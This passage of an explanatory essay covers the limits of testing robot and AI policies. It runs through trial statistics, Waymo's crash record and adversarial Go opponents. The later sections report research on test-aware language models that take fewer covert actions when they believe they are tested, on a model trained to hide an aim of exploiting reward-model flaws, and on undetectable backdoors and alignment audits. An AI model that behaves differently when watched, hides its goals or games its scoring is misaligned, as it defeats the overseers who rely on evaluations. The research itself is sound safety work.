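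Even a careful test covers only the conditions it sampled. RL-100's pouring policy, for example, had a perfect record but was much less reliable with a new container. Testers can run new trials to measure performance in the new setting, but they have to know that the setting matters.

Further training produces a new policy, so the count of perfect trials restarts from zero. *Physical AI* points out that changing how often the robot receives commands, or how many past observations it sees, also alters the system under test.

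### Better statistics from few robot trials

Robot tests are small because someone usually has to reset the scene after each attempt. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that with 10 trials and a success rate near 50%, the 95% interval extends about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task, which narrows the interval to about 10 points either way.

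Vincent and colleagues looked for the highest lower bound that a given number of trials can support. Their method adds a random number U between 0 and 1 to the number of successes before calculating the bound. This sounds odd, but successes come in whole numbers, so the ordinary formula is usually more cautious than its stated 95%. The random number removes the excess caution. After a perfect run, the bound becomes

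p = [0.05 / (1 − U)]^(1/n)

With 30 successes and U = 0.5, this gives 92.6% instead of 90.5%. In one case in 20, U is above 0.95 and the method returns a bound of 100%, which is wrong for any policy that ever fails. This is exactly the error rate that 95% confidence allows. Two teams with identical results can publish different bounds because they drew different values of U, which makes the method awkward for a single safety decision.

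Comparing two policies is harder still, because chance affects both results. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy. With 20 trials each, the worse policy would do at least as well as the better one about three times in ten.

Running a few more trials after an unclear result and testing again raises the risk of a false discovery. If a tester applies an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points, that risk rises to about 14%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called STEP, which lets testers check the results after every pair of trials. The tester sets a maximum number of trials in advance, and STEP spreads the permitted 5% risk over all the checks. The test stops early if one policy is clearly better, and the result is inconclusive if the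 evidence is still weak at the end. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

STEP counts only success and failure. Its successor, N-SCORE, can also use partial credit, such as the share of a task that the robot completed. As Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe it, the method keeps a running total of evidence X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it updates the total to

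Xₙ₊₁ = [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)] · Xₙ

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and ξ sets how strongly one pair counts. The tester declares the new policy better once X reaches 20.

The test works like the bets of a gambler who starts with one pound and keeps betting that the new policy will score higher. If the new policy is no better, the bets do not make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 pounds is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop at any time without raising the risk of a false discovery above 5%. If ξ is 0.5, the total grows by half each time the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, so eight such results in a row are enough to reach 20 pounds.

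Partial credit provides evidence even when both policies fail. If the new policy completes 80% of the task and the old one 40%, the total rises by 20%, whereas counting only successes would make the pair a draw. Across five real tasks, a standard comparison would have used 500 attempts, STEP 376 and N-SCORE 286. An older sequential method needed 260 with the same partial scores, so most of the saving on these tasks came from the scoring. On one task, none of the methods gave a conclusive result within 50 trials per policy.

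With partial credit, though, a policy that always gets the plug to the rim but never inserts it may score higher than one that sometimes fails early and sometimes completes the job. Showing that one policy is better than another also doesn't establish whether either is good enough to use.

Research groups run and report trials differently. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a Toyota Research Institute team that ran 50 real-world trials for each combination of task, policy and condition. The trials were in random order, and the testers did not know which policy was in control. RoboArena, a project at seven institutions, also used blind comparisons but did not report confidence intervals or the number of trials per policy.

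Simulation can supply many more trials, but the simulator may be wrong. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) aims to provide confidence intervals for real performance despite such errors. Another option is to build the guarantee into the controller. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) add a corrective layer beneath an imitator and prove limits on how far disturbances can push the system off course. Their guarantee needs no trials, but it requires a partial mathematical model of the system and assumptions about its stability. They tested it only in numerical experiments.

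### Driving research that combines imitation with reward

Self-driving cars provide far more evidence than any laboratory robot. However, recordings of ordinary driving contain few near-crashes, which is the problem that reward training is meant to solve.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, studied this at Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. They used more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. Their method, BC-SAC, trains a policy to maximize

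expected return + λ · E[log π(a | s)]

where the second term is the average over the demonstrations and rewards copying the human driver. The return measures only safety. The car loses reward when it comes within a metre of another vehicle or of the road's edge. Everything else, such as keeping a natural speed, has to come from the copying term. This division makes the reward easy to write, but the policy gets no direct penalty for breaking traffic rules.

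The team also trained a classifier to pick out difficult scenes, in which an existing driving program was likely to crash or nearly crash. All the policies in the table trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. A failure means colliding or leaving the road, and route progress is the distance covered compared with the human driver's. MGAIL is a method related to GAIL that learns by imitation while practising in the simulator.

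| Training | Failures in hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in full test set | Route progress in full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL, the best imitator. On the full test set it failed slightly more often, but the difference was no larger than the variation between training runs. BC-SAC also drove shorter distances, which gave it fewer chances to crash. Adding a small reward for progress increased the distance without making the policy much less safe.

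The simulator may have counted some failures unfairly. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so a car that slowed down more than the original driver might be hit from behind. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each method. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of MGAIL's, another vehicle hit the car after it had departed from the recording. But 7 of BC-SAC's failures involved driving into the wrong lane or merging badly, which MGAIL never did in this sample.

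These results come entirely from simulation. Lu and colleagues don't report that Waymo's robotaxis use BC-SAC, and Waymo's safety data don't show it either, so the robotaxis' record can't be credited to this method.

### What 271 million miles show

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, whoever was at fault.

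The second figure rests on very few crashes. Waymo says that its cars had 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 instead of 58. Chance could greatly affect a count that small. But even if the expected number for Waymo's cars were 8.8, the upper end of a 95% interval, the reduction would still be about 85%.

The comparison is hard to make fair because Waymo has to report even minor collisions, while people leave many of theirs unreported. The company adjusts the human figures for unreported injury crashes but does not adjust them for the most serious crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, presents the company's methods and covers the first 56.7 million miles.

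The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, independently analysed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for people. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

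Two separate analyses therefore support the claim that Waymo's cars crash much less often than the average human driver on the streets where they operate. The average driver is a modest standard, because the human figures include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

Deaths are too rare for the same comparison. If crashes occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm), so ruling out a rate of λ takes about 3/λ miles without a crash. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this to the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. Waymo has driven nearly that far, but says its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, which it counts together with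 serious injuries.

The record also combines every version of the software. Waymo explains that splitting the miles between versions would leave too few for each, and that it evaluates every new release separately before use. People have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison, so by the same formula a new version would need about 14 million miles without one to show that it was safer than people. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so this might take only weeks. But showing that the new version was no worse than Waymo's past record would take about 270 million miles without a serious crash, as many as the fleet has driven so far.

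A faulty update can therefore go unnoticed in the crash statistics for a long time, particularly if the fault appears only in unusual situations. The statistics don't include, for example, a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Other kinds of report have exposed several such faults. According to RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026), Waymo recalled its software because cars were passing stopped school buses, and it had updated all 2,895 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, then opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after it.

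Another fault appeared in bad weather on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car slowed down for a flooded road but drove in anyway. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles. A later recall covered 3,871 vehicles, after cars drove into closed freeway construction zones in at least 13 incidents, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways because the company has driven relatively few miles on them.

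These recalls also show why miles driven by a fleet are not fully independent. Thousands of cars with the same software may all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make different ones. A storm that floods many roads could trigger that mistake in all of them within an hour.

### Opponents that search for failures

Other road users rarely try to make a car fail, so its record in ordinary use can be almost useless for predicting what happens when someone does. Suppose a policy fails in one situation in a billion. A million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of finding that situation, but an opponent who knows it can recreate it every time.

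The clearest example comes from Go. KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, is far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents solely to beat it. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though human amateurs could beat them easily. They won by leading KataGo into positions it misjudged badly, where it made mistakes that a decent human player would avoid.

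The strategy also worked against other top Go programs that the opponents had never practised against, and a strong human player could learn it and win without a computer's help. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself, but those games hardly ever reached the positions that the strategy leads to.

Developers can train a program on the attacks they know about. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for Go programs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Some stopped the original attacks, but newly trained opponents beat every defended program. Go should be a favourable case for the defenders, because the rules are simple, the programs are extremely strong and they always play against an opponent trying to beat them.

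Play revealed the weaknesses, so black-box testing can find far more if the tester searches for failures instead of sampling ordinary situations. But an unsuccessful search shows only that this searcher found nothing in the time available, and does not give a bound like 0.05^(1/n).

### Faults that no query will find

Some behaviours cannot be found by any practical search. A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that makes a network behave differently when its input contains a secret signal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that someone who trains a network can hide a backdoor so well that no efficient tester who can only query the network will find it. Even with the original network without the backdoor for comparison, such a tester could not find a single input on which the two differ.

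The proof assumes, as digital signature schemes do, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. The secret signal acts like a password that lets the person who planted the backdoor use it at once. If the signal were one particular value of a 128-bit code, a tester who tried a billion values a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

The theorem covers networks that sort inputs into two classes, including policies that choose between two actions. It does not suggest that ordinary training produces such backdoors by accident. It matters most when a developer buys a network from someone else or can't be sure who had access to the training. Goal misgeneralisation can arise without sabotage, but varied tests can at least expose it.

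### Language models that recognise tests

A policy can recognise a test without a secret signal if the test looks different from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked language models to classify 1,000 prompts and conversation records from 61 datasets as tests or real use. Given one example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%.

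A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that knowledge. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, examines whether such knowledge affects behaviour. The researchers trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. For OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested than if they did not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

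By 2026, the problem had begun to limit what outside testers could conclude. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that Apollo Research tested an early version and found that it often mentioned being tested. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) also says that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use.

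The zero-failure bound is weaker if a policy can recognise tests. Suppose it recognises a test with probability d and then never fails, and otherwise fails at its real rate f. Its failure rate in tests is (1 − d)f, and 1,000 trials without a failure show only that this is below about 0.3%. The real rate could therefore be as high as 3% if the policy recognises 90% of tests, and 30% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises every test, the trials set no limit on its real failure rate, however many are run.

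Testers can make tests more realistic or study records of actual use. Narrowly trained robot policies are much less likely than language models to have any concept of a test, but they too can respond to a cue present only in the laboratory.

### Audits with and without internal access

An auditor with access to a network's internals can avoid some of these problems by examining what the network computes as well as what it does. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity in the model related to recognising tests, and then suppressed them. The model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of these experiments. The researchers could not have run this check through queries alone, although suppressing a pattern may also change other things about the model.

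*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether auditors could find a language model's hidden aim. Anthropic trained the model to exploit known flaws in the programs that score such models during training. The model did things that those programs were supposed to favour, even when users would not want them, and it did not admit to this aim when asked. Four teams that did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

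The result fits the idea that internal access helps, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team failed at random, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without access. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, since the successful teams had both. The teams' techniques included searching the training data and using *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's activity down into many features that people can often label.

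Later work replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a single agent found the same hidden aim in 13% of its attempts, and that combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. The combined system still missed the aim in more than half of its attempts, although three human teams had found it.

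*AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools on a wider range of cases, using 56 language models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a particular country. The models do not disclose these behaviours when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools that examine the internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, particularly those that used another model to generate a wide variety of questions. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent, apparently because it could not make good use of their output.

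These findings appear to conflict with those of the four human teams, but the conditions differed. In the first audit, access included the training data, which may have described the aim almost directly. *AuditBench* tested whether particular tools improved an agent's results. Its results also depended heavily on how the developers had planted a behaviour. Models that learned it from demonstrations were harder to audit than those that learned it from written descriptions. Further training against confession also made auditing harder, and the better-hidden behaviours matter most for safety.

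### The limits of looking inside

A sceptic can reply that tools for reading internals can miss things, just as trials can. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), from Anthropic, traces the steps by which a language model reached its answers. It reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even then captured only part of what the model was doing, so an auditor who relied on it could not explain most of the model's behaviour.

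*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, compared ways to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity. A simple detector trained directly on the activity worked better than detectors built on more elaborate tools called sparse autoencoders, especially for unfamiliar kinds of request. But the simple detector needs labelled examples of what it should detect, so it is less useful against problems nobody has thought of.

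Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a second kind of backdoor that testers can't detect even with full access to the weights and the training data. This theoretical result covers only certain simple networks trained in a particular way, but it means that an auditor with complete access can still miss a hidden rule.

A clean audit is still some evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that the audit would find such an aim 42% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to

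(0.1 × 0.58) / (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9) = 6%

An audit that found 95% of hidden aims would reduce it to about 0.6%. Auditors can measure detection rates only on models with planted aims, so the calculation assumes that aims that develop by accident are as easy to find.
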